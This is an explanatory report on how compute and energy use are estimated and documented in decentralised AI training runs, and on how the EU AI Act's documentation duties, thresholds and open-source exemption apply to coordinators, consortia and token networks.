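# Recording compute and energy use in decentralised AI training

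## How a model is trained on machines its makers do not control

Decentralised AI training means training one AI model on computers that belong to many owners and exchange their work over the internet. Most large models are trained in data centres that a single company owns or rents, and that company can usually find out how long its chips ran and how much electricity they used. A decentralised project often cannot, because its machines may be in universities, cloud companies' data centres or strangers' homes. This matters legally because some laws, most directly the EU's AI Act, require whoever releases certain models to document the computing and energy used to train them.

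### Parameters, operations and energy

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns input text into output text. The training program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the model predict each next token, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Doing this once for a batch of text is a training step, and a large model goes through many thousands of steps.

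Training consists of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication. For each token, a standard language model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to produce a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameters then takes about 4 FLOP per parameter, so the usual rule of thumb for training is 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

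Take a small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text:

6 × 10^9 parameters × (2 × 10^10) tokens = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

Most of the chips that do this work are graphics processors, or GPUs. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a theoretical peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Training never reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of the peak (a share called utilisation), the chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and takes 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours, to complete a job of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The job uses 83 GPU-hours whether one chip does it alone or ten chips do it in a little over eight hours, as long as utilisation stays the same. A single chip drawing 0.7 kilowatts throughout would consume about 58 kilowatt-hours. The rest of the server and the cooling use additional energy.

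In this calculation, the operation count depended only on the model's size and the amount of text, while the hours and kilowatt-hours depended on the machine's peak speed, utilisation and power draw. In a decentralised run, different people hold these two sets of facts.

### Why training stayed in one building, and what changed

The simplest way to train one model on many chips is to give each chip a full copy of the model and a share of every batch. After each step, the chips average their proposed changes so that all copies are identical again before the next step begins. No chip can continue until all of them have finished exchanging changes. In frontier training, this exchange happens several times per second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, and each one moves an amount of data comparable to the size of the model.

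Data centres use special cabling to move data between machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second for links inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second for links between servers. Machines joined by the public internet get hundreds of mega*bits* per second, with delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds, compared with a few microseconds in a data centre. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, by the simple method over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run of some 235,000 exchanges would take 5,000 years.

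Unreliable machines are the other obstacle. Even in a data centre, chips fail often. Training of Meta's Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. The operator of a fixed cluster can swap in a spare and restart from the last saved copy. Avraham and colleagues point out that this does not work where participants leave every few minutes, because the run would spend its time restarting.

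DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, reduced how often sites need to exchange data. Each site takes the current parameters and trains alone for many "inner" steps on its own portion of the text, then sends out only the net change in its parameters. An "outer" step averages the changes from all sites and applies the average to the shared model, from which every site starts again. According to Epoch AI, sites could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

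Model quality falls as training is spread across more sites. Going from one site to eight reduces quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times the FLOP of a centralised run to get the same result. A decentralised project may therefore have more compute and electricity use to account for than a centralised one of equal quality.

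Compression shrinks the exchanges further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that contributors trained over ordinary internet links. After 30 inner steps, each contributor's software divided most of its net change into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. It rounded each of these to 2 bits and added 12 bits to mark its position. Each block therefore took 896 bits, instead of the 131,072 needed to send it in full at 32 bits a number, a 146-fold reduction. The software carried most of the unsent remainder over into the next round. Contributors trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent an average of 70 seconds on everything to do with the exchange. INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model one-seventh the size, needed 8.3 minutes of exchange for about every 38 minutes of training.

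Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilization" of about 94.5%, meaning the share of *time* the chips spent training. The 40% in the calculation above was a share of peak *speed*. Using 94.5% there instead would overstate the work of the same chips more than twofold.

Another approach splits the model itself. In Agora, a system built by the company Pluralis Research, each participant holds only a few of the model's layers, and the text passes through one participant after another. Pluralis compresses the signals between them about a hundredfold. Because no machine has to hold the whole model, gaming graphics cards can help train models too big for their memory.

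Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out. In this later phase, the model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that score well. Remote machines can generate the attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model while other machines update the model itself. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run of this kind, had contributions from more than 800 nodes (a node is one participating machine or group of machines). According to Epoch AI, generating the attempts took four times as much compute as training on them. Most of the computation in such a run therefore goes into producing text for the model to learn from.

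### Distributed and decentralised training

Writers often use "distributed" and "decentralised" as synonyms. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) proposed a distinction in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In their scheme, distributed training runs across several physically distant pools of computing under one central coordinator; their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Decentralised training uses computing that a community provides and has no central coordinator.

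No existing training system meets the second definition if it is taken literally. Kryś and colleagues write that no training protocol is yet fully decentralised, and their own example of the category is INTELLECT-1, whose organisers decided who could join. Pluralis describes its network as leaderless during training, but it runs a central service that admits each machine and assigns it part of the model.

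For record-keeping, ownership of the machines is the more useful way to tell distributed training from decentralised training. Training is distributed when one organisation trains a model across several sites that it controls or rents. It is decentralised when many independent contributors train one model together over the internet. Decentralised runs nearly always have a coordinator, a person, company or group that organises them. Labels on project pages are a poor guide to which kind of training was used. Transformer applies "decentralized" to technology giants that link their own data centres, while Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls the company's 40-billion-parameter Consilience run "distributed", although it is decentralised.

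### Who supplies the machines

The oldest common arrangement is for a research consortium to train a model on a public supercomputer. In 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French state. BigScience did not own the hardware, although the training was not decentralised because it happened in one place. The arrangement is still in use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model this way, and Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, reports on pretraining a model with about 1 trillion parameters on shared public machines.

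A company may also design the run and invite outsiders to supply the chips. Prime Intellect did this in 2024 with INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. Only approved contributors could take part. At its largest, the run used 112 H100s across 14 nodes.

Covenant-72B was trained without an approved list of participants. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in cryptocurrency, and anyone with suitable equipment could join or leave at will. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so they were unlikely to be hobbyists. At least 70 separate participants contributed over the run.

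The main precedent for computing on volunteers' home machines is Folding@home, a protein-simulation project that had around 280,000 GPUs at its peak. No language-model training project has been that large. The closest equivalent in 2026 was Pluralis-8B, which 330 contributor nodes, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained between 14 May and 23 June alongside machines that Pluralis ran itself. Each node needed at least 80 gigabytes of memory to join, and the median node had 504, far more than a household computer, which suggests that many of the consumer cards were in rented or professional machines.

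Pluralis-8B is small, at 8.6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Covenant-72B, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, was the largest decentralised pretraining run on record when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026. More recently, Macrocosmos, another team that builds on Bittensor, announced training at a larger scale of a hundred billion parameters in *Orion-100B*. In April 2026, *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, a post on BlockEden.xyz's company blog, reported that the Covenant team had left the network and that a successor project, Teutonic, intended to train a model of 1 trillion parameters. The post described a plan, not a completed run.

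Openly developed models trained on conventional hardware are still well ahead of decentralised ones. Marin, a project that publishes its code and training logs as it goes, used donated computing to train a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). The model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens (Dial, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, 2026). That is about sixteen times as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on. But decentralised projects are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated that their training compute has grown about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with 5 times for frontier models. The larger projects now have good reason to ask whether a legal duty applies to them.

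### What the coordinator knows and what the hardware owner knows

The operator of a training run can work out how many operations the contributors performed for the model without seeing their machines. Its training record holds the model's size, the tokens processed, the steps taken and the updates accepted, which allow a calculation much like the sum above. The record does not show how much electricity the machines used. Avraham and colleagues write that once a contributor's node has joined, it runs on hardware that the operator neither owns nor controls, and that the operator has no privileged channel for inspecting it or confirming that it does its work. The operator sees the messages that nodes exchange to coordinate and any measurements each contributor chooses to send. The set of machines also kept changing during the Pluralis-8B run, which logged 669 arrivals and 607 departures in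 40 days.

Hardware owners have records of what their machines consumed. A supercomputing centre has power meters on its equipment, a cloud firm can log the hours of every chip it rents out, and a person at home gets an electricity bill, though it also covers the rest of the household. But they may not be able to tell how much of that consumption went into the finished model. In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the scoring software accepted an average of 16.9. Part of the surplus was deliberate, since it allowed the run to replace anyone who dropped out, and part came from updates that failed the checks. About seven participants per round therefore did work that never reached the model's parameters. The owners' meters include the electricity used for that work, but a count of accepted updates omits it.

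## Deciding whether the EU duty applies

Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI sets out the minimum contents. As worded on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page, point 2(d) covers the "computational resources used to train the model", for example as a number of FLOP, plus the training time and other relevant details. Point 2(e) covers the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the energy consumption may derive it from the computing used. These requirements apply "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a small project may be able to file a shorter document, but the Annex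 sets no size below which a provider can omit either figure.

The main guide to who must provide this documentation is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a project that departs from them should be ready to explain why. Some of the guidelines' cross-references are wrong. For example, paragraph 15 cites paragraph 115 for the meaning of "training compute", but paragraph 118 explains it.

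### General-purpose models and the 10^23 test

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. This definition sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission added an indicative test in paragraph 17. A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), images from text or video from text.

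The rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token is enough to place the best-known open runs:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Marin 535B | 23 billion (of 535 billion) | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

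Pluralis-8B and INTELLECT-1 fall short of the line, and Covenant-72B is almost five times over it.

The test has exceptions in both directions (paragraph 20). A model that passes it but can do only a narrow range of tasks is not general-purpose. The European Commission's examples are a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech, and models that only play chess, forecast weather or sharpen images. A model below 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it handles a wide range of tasks well. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives only the numerical test, so a coordinator who reads only that summary will miss both exceptions.

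The second exception could matter to decentralised projects. Pluralis-8B has more parameters than any of the eight models the Commission used to justify its threshold, the largest of which has 3.8 billion. It falls under 10^23 FLOP because it trained on far less text. A coordinator whose model is just below the threshold should keep its benchmark results with the compute estimate, in case someone later argues that the model is more capable than expected from its FLOP count.

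### Placing the model on the EU market

The duty begins only when someone places the model on the EU market. Under Article 3(9) and (10), that means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. The European Commission's examples include uploading the model to a public repository for download, offering it through an API (an interface through which other software sends it requests) and building it into a chatbot or phone app. Using the model only for internal processes can also count, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU.

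"Commercial activity" is the hardest part of this test to apply. The Commission does not define it in the guidelines, but refers readers to the Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product rules, and to case-by-case assessment. A company that releases a model to promote its network or token would struggle to call the release non-commercial. A university group that publishes a model alongside a paper has a better argument, and a footnote in the guidelines gives it some support. According to the footnote, when the Commission set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP, it disregarded several smaller models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The footnote only explains the choice of threshold and does not exempt researchers.

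The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established (Article 2(1)(a), reproduced as it stood after the July 2026 amendments in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider outside the EU must normally appoint an authorised representative in the EU before release.

A coordinator may instead keep the model out of the EU, but has to exclude distribution and use there "in a clear and unequivocal way" (paragraph 59). If a company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. With this exclusion, the licence would probably not count as free and open-source, because the Commission does not accept licences that restrict who may use the model in this way.

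Decentralised training also raises a question that none of the Commission's examples covers, which is whether sharing parameters during training counts as releasing the model. In a run like Covenant-72B, participants' machines repeatedly receive the current parameters, and some of those machines may be in the EU. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which suggests that sharing parameters for training is not a release. Posting intermediate versions to a public repository looks much more like a release, and a project that does so should assume that the duty may start with the first upload.

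### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) may exempt a project that publishes its model from the documentation duty. An exempt provider does not have to prepare the Annex XI documentation or the separate documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems. Under Article 54(6), an exempt provider outside the EU does not need a representative either. Every provider must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

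To qualify, a model needs more than downloadable parameters. Its licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, and the provider must also publish information on its architecture and use. The European Commission expects the usage information to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities, limitations and the technical means needed to build it into a system. Under paragraph 83, disqualifying licence terms include restricting use to research or non-commercial purposes, forbidding redistribution, requiring an extra licence above a certain number of users, and requiring separate commercial licences for specific uses. A licence may still require attribution or the same terms for derived models, and it may contain proportionate safety restrictions on dangerous uses.

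The provider must not monetise the model either. Paragraph 86 lists four arrangements that the Commission regards as monetisation:

- free academic use with payment for commercial use or for use above a certain scale;
- paid technical support or other services without which the model would not work or be accessible;
- compulsory purchase of support, training or maintenance;
- hosting only on the provider's own platform, where users pay or see paid advertisements.

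Providers can offer optional paid services as long as the model stays free and open, and the European Commission disregards monetisation in transactions between microenterprises, the smallest class of company in EU law. Under paragraph 87, the Commission treats requiring personal data in exchange for the model like a charge, unless the provider uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing from it. A project could therefore lose its exemption if its download form collects names and email addresses for a mailing list.

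The exemption depends on whether the provider requires compensation for access, use, modification or distribution. On this reading, a hypothetical network that pays people in tokens for supplying computing, then releases the finished model under an open licence, keeps the exemption because users pay nothing for the model. The tokens do make the release look more commercial, but that bears on the separate test of whether the model is on the market at all. If users had to buy or hold tokens before they could download or run the model, that requirement would be a price and the network would lose the exemption. The network could sell fast hosted access for tokens and keep the exemption, provided that anyone could download the same model and run it elsewhere.

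Suppose another network splits the model among its participants, publishes no complete copy and sells access through its own website. It does not qualify for the exemption for two reasons: the parameters are not public, and exclusive paid hosting is on the list in paragraph 86. It still would not qualify if it replaced subscriptions with advertising. If its model is general-purpose, the network must provide the full documentation, including the energy figure, even if volunteers donated every chip. It could qualify for the exemption by publishing the parameters, with the necessary information, under an open licence and keeping the website as an optional service.

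A project can also lose the exemption after release, for example by adopting a more restrictive licence for the next version. Further development by the same provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle (paragraph 23), and the documentation has to cover the whole lifecycle. By the time the exemption is lost, contributors may have left and their power readings may no longer exist. Collecting the figures during training is much easier than reconstructing them, so a coordinator who may want to charge for the model later should keep records from the start.

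### Why exempt projects still have to count

An open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the duty. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This total includes work that the estimates in the table leave out, such as generating non-public synthetic data. The Commission can change the threshold, and can use other criteria to designate a model below it as having systemic risk.

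Most open projects therefore owe the AI Office no record of compute or energy, but they still need a compute estimate to know that they are below the 10^25 threshold. In paragraph 31 of its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission says it expects providers to estimate cumulative training compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, Article 52(1) of the Act requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most. If it is below, the guidelines say the provider should closely monitor actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. A provider that doesn't track its compute is unlikely to meet the two-week deadline if it crosses the threshold.

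The Commission assumes a conventional developer. It quotes a recital of the Act according to which training takes considerable planning and an "upfront allocation of compute resources", so providers can tell in advance whether they will pass the threshold. An open network may have no such allocation, because nobody knows how many machines will join. But its coordinator decides the size of the model and the amount of training text, and can estimate the compute from those. The coordinator needs to revise the estimate whenever the plan changes. If new contributors join halfway through and the coordinator decides to train on twice as much text, the two weeks may run from that decision, long before the run reaches 10^25.

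Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times as much compute to reach the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. At the 20-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for decentralised training, that gap would close in about a year. Covenant's successor project has planned a trillion-parameter run that could reach the threshold sooner. If all the parameters were active for every token, that run would cross it after about 1.7 trillion tokens, about 1.5 times as many as Covenant-72B was trained on.

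The correct count for Marin uses the 23 billion parameters that are active for any one token and gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. Putting all 535 billion of its parameters into the formula gives 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. The European Commission offers the simple formula only for "some dense large language models", meaning models that use all their parameters for every token.

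If an open project crosses the threshold, its provider must produce the Annex XI documentation, including the energy figure. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. It is hard to see how a coordinator would physically secure machines that belong to strangers.

A provider may argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class despite its compute (Article 52(2)), and decentralised projects would have better grounds than most. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. Because training across many sites yields less capability per FLOP, a decentralised model trained with 10^25 FLOP may be well behind the best models of its day. But the provider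 must prove its case, and the obligations continue to apply while the European Commission considers it. Safety measures do not support the argument, because the Commission treats them as ways to manage the risk, not as evidence that the model poses none.

### Building on an existing model

Many projects start from a model that someone else released. Their coordinators become providers only if they change the model significantly. The European Commission's indicative test, in paragraph 63, is whether the modification took more than one third as much training compute as the original model.

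If a project retrains all of a model's parameters without changing its size, it reaches the threshold at about one third as many tokens as the original training run used, because compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. For Covenant-72B, the threshold is about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 370 billion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify.

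If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, paragraph 64 supplies a fallback:

- If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The fallbacks are usually stricter than the real value. Had the Covenant team kept its training text secret, someone modifying the model might have had to use 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the threshold, which they would have reached after about 77 billion tokens instead of 370 billion. An exempt open project has a reason to publish its compute even though Article 53(1)(a) does not require it to, because doing so gives everyone who builds on the model a higher and more certain threshold.

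A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, including its compute and energy, and can claim the open-source exemption on the same conditions as anyone else. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified version is automatically classed as having systemic risk too, however little compute the modifier used in absolute terms, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

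The rule applies to modifications of a model that is already general-purpose. The Commission does not explain how to treat a project that takes a model trained with, say, 6 × 10^22 FLOP and adds another 6 × 10^22, so that only the total exceeds 10^23. It is safer to count the compute from both stages, since both contributed to the finished model.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models placed on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline would apply to BigScience's BLOOM, from 2022, if it is within scope, but not to Covenant-72B or other models from 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding information, evaluating models, requiring changes and imposing fines.

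The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling is therefore €15 million for any organisation with turnover below €500 million, whether it is a volunteer project or a medium-sized company. Refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would be hard to carry out on an openly published model, since anyone may already have a copy.

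The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from them that the Office expects providers to have already checked their models against the general-purpose and systemic-risk criteria, drafted the documentation and appointed a representative. He infers that it also expects them to have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for showing compliance, or to have met its three chapters in some other way. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he has seen the requests first-hand but also has an interest in providers taking them seriously.

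Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received information requests from the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the recipients as leading developers and the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) notes that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These accounts suggest that the energy records of a small open project are a low priority for the Commission, but a complaint could change that quickly. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. A decentralised run has dozens or hundreds of outside participants, and any of them may notice if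 the coordinator's figures look wrong.

### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in full as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The later deadlines that received most of the publicity apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in regulated products. The timeline in *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), updated in October 2026, still gives August 2025 as the start date for the chapter on general-purpose models.

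The omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, submit simplified technical documentation. Small projects could easily assume this covers the compute and energy entries in Annex XI. It does not, because the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the change to Annex IV, which lists the documentation for high-risk systems.

Two other changes do affect model providers. A new Article 4a allows them, subject to safeguards, to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. The omnibus also makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). A coordinator that trains a model and runs a chatbot on it would therefore answer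 to the AI Office for both.

No official technical standard exists yet for these records. According to European Parliament Research, as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models. A provider that followed a harmonised standard would be legally presumed to comply, a presumption the Code of Practice cannot create. For now, a coordinator has to choose a counting method and be able to defend it.

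## Deciding who in a collaboration must keep the record

The AI Act makes a model's provider responsible for the documentation. In a collaborative project, the provider might be the team that designed the run, the institution that paid for it, the network that brought the machines together or the person who posted the finished files, and often none of them owns the hardware.

### What makes someone a provider

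Article 3(3) of the Act defines the provider as whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. A provider can be an individual, a company, a public authority or any "other body". To identify its provider, a project has to establish who developed the model or had it developed, and whose name it will be released under.

The wording is ambiguous because the part about release could apply only to a body that has others develop its model. Anyone who develops a model would then be a provider, even if somebody else published it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* applies the release condition in both cases, so a provider must have released the model as well as developed it or had it developed. The examples in the Commission's guidelines fit that reading.

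The definition of a provider does not depend on owning or controlling hardware. A company that rents every chip it uses can be a provider, and a supercomputing centre does not become one by supplying machine time. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) allows for these being different parties. Its documentation form lets a model provider enter "N/A" for training energy if it cannot estimate the figure because it lacks critical information from "a compute or hardware provider". The duty to keep the record can therefore fall on a party that has no access to the energy meters.

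Data-protection law uses a different test. According to *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers*, guidance from the French data protection authority (CNIL), the responsible party is whoever decides why and how personal data are used, and the choice of hardware and software is one of the essential decisions. A project whose training text contains personal data has to identify that party separately, and it may not be the one that must keep the compute and energy record.

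### What the guidelines say about collaborations

Paragraph 51 of the guidelines gives four examples of who counts as the provider. In the first, one party develops a model and releases it, and is the provider. In the second, a party releases a model that someone else developed on its behalf, and the party that releases it is the provider. In the third, a developer uploads its model to a repository that another company hosts. The developer is the provider, so a site such as Hugging Face does not have to keep a compute record for the models its users upload.

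In the fourth example, a "collaborative or consortium" has different people or organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market. The coordinator is usually the provider, but the group itself may be, and the European Commission wants this assessed case by case. The law firm Freshfields also reads the paragraph as making the coordinator the typical provider.

The Commission does not explain what makes someone a coordinator, or when the collective should take the coordinator's place. The AI Office's 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* contained the same example almost word for word. After the consultation, the Commission raised the compute threshold for general-purpose models tenfold but did not clarify the example. The law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *EU Commission* (2025), lists new material on models built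 into AI systems and on keeping a model out of the EU, but nothing new on collaborations.

The European Commission says in a footnote that control over a model's weights (its parameters) may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or a later party has modified the model. By analogy, a project should ask who holds the complete weights and can decide to publish them. It could also ask who chose the model's size and training text, who owns the name, and who controls the account that will post the files. If the answer to every question is the same party, that party is very probably the provider.

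### A university consortium with a lead partner

Suppose six universities train a 30-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, using a national supercomputer. The training compute is about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, above the threshold for a general-purpose model. One university leads the project, signs the agreement with the computing centre and posts the model. That university is the likely provider, even though the computing centre has the power meters.

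The case for the consortium itself is stronger if it publishes under its own name, as BigScience did with BLOOM, and has a steering committee that decides on the release. It is stronger still if the partners have set up an association or foundation for the purpose. In research grants, the "coordinator" is often the partner that handles the money and reports to the funder, while another partner designs the run and publishes the result. That other partner fits Article 3(3) better than the coordinator does.

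Article 2(8) of the AI Act, reproduced in the legal archive ETO AGORA, is binding and exempts research, testing and development only before a model reaches the market. A consortium that trains a model and never releases it therefore owes no record. If it publishes the model for companies to use, Article 2(8) no longer applies, and the consortium has to argue that the release was not a commercial activity. Universities cannot rely on *Recital 109* for a broader exemption. It refers to "excluding the need for compliance" for people who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes, and encourages them to comply voluntarily, but a recital only helps to interpret the articles of an EU law and cannot create an exemption that they lack.

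It is unclear whether a consortium without legal personality can itself be responsible for keeping the record. The words "other body" seem broad enough to cover one, but the Commission would still need someone to contact and possibly fine, and the lead university is the easiest partner to find. It is also the most likely to still exist when old records are needed. Under the Code of Practice, signatories keep superseded versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. A project office funded for four years will have closed by then.

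### A company that runs an open swarm

In the easiest of the four cases, a company designs the model, writes the training software, decides who may join, combines the contributors' updates and publishes the result under its own name. Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis with Pluralis-8B, though both models are too small to meet the 10^23 test. The company is the provider however one describes the contributors. If they merely supplied computing, as a cloud firm would, the company developed the model. If they were developers, the company had it developed, as in the second example in paragraph 51.

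The assessment depends on who did what, so a company of this kind does not change it merely by saying, as such companies like to, that the community trained the model. If a separate community body chose what to train, held the parameters and published the model under its own name, while the company only maintained the software, that body would probably be the provider. The guidelines do not specify whether two companies that release a model under both their names share the duty.

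An early leak would be harder to classify. In a run like Covenant-72B, every participant receives the whole model, so any of them could publish an unfinished version before the organisers do. Neither the company nor the participant would fit the definition well, because the company that developed the version did not choose to release it, and the participant who did developed only a small part. The risk is lower in a system such as Pluralis's, where each participant holds only some of the layers.

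### A token network with a foundation behind it

A network that pays contributors in cryptocurrency can have several layers of organisation. The blockchain handles the payments, a separate team runs a training project on it, a foundation may hold the trademark and a reserve of tokens, and token holders may vote on spending. Covenant-72B, which ran on Bittensor, is the main example among training runs above 10^23 FLOP.

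The likely provider is the team that designs the run and publishes the model under its name. The underlying network recruits and pays the contributors, but that does not amount to developing a model. If the foundation commissions the run, pays for it and releases the model under its own trademark, the foundation is the provider and the team has worked on its behalf. A foundation that only gives research grants is much less likely to meet the definition of a provider.

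This becomes more complicated if token holders decide by vote what to train, how much to spend and when to publish. They then resemble the collective in the fourth example of paragraph 51, and the foundation can argue that it only carries out their decisions. Such a group is often called a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which makes decisions and moves money through programs on a blockchain. Barbe (2026), in a master's thesis at Maastricht University, writes that most legal systems do not recognise DAOs as legal persons and that courts may reclassify them as partnerships. The EU's regulation on crypto-assets does not recognise them as distinct legal entities either.

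The phrase "other body" might still bring a DAO within Article 3(3), but it is much less clear who would then pay a fine. In many countries partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts, so a court that treated the DAO as a partnership might make its members liable, including people who bought a few tokens and never voted. If there is a foundation, the AI Office would naturally send any request there first, because a foundation is a legal person, whether or not it is the provider.

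The Fine Print's 2024 blog post *If DAOs Are Really Autonomous, They Could Be Regulated As AI Systems* suggests that the Act may already have given some DAOs a form of legal status, as AI systems, with liability falling on certain roles. Even if that is right, it concerns the software that runs the organisation and does not settle whether a DAO is the provider of a language model that its members trained.

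Teams also leave these networks, as the Covenant team left Bittensor. The definition does not make a successor the provider of a model that its predecessor released. The duty stays with whoever placed the model on the market, so that party needs to keep its own copy of the training record somewhere it can still access after leaving.

### A leaderless group whose model a stranger uploads

Groups that call themselves leaderless usually have someone in charge of part of the work. Kryś and colleagues write that most networks are centralised in at least one of two ways: a single server combines the updates, or an organisation assigns work to the machines, monitors them and manages resources. If three maintainers choose the training text, set the size of the model and approve changes to the code, they are coordinators, even if the project's website calls them something else.

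Kryś and colleagues also consider a true peer-to-peer network, in which the machines organise the work among themselves, and warn that it might have no obvious point of accountability. Suppose such a network finishes a model, and an outsider downloads the parameters and posts them to a public repository. The contributors developed the model but did not release it, while the outsider released it without having developed it or had it developed. On the Commission's reading of Article 3(3), the model may have no provider.

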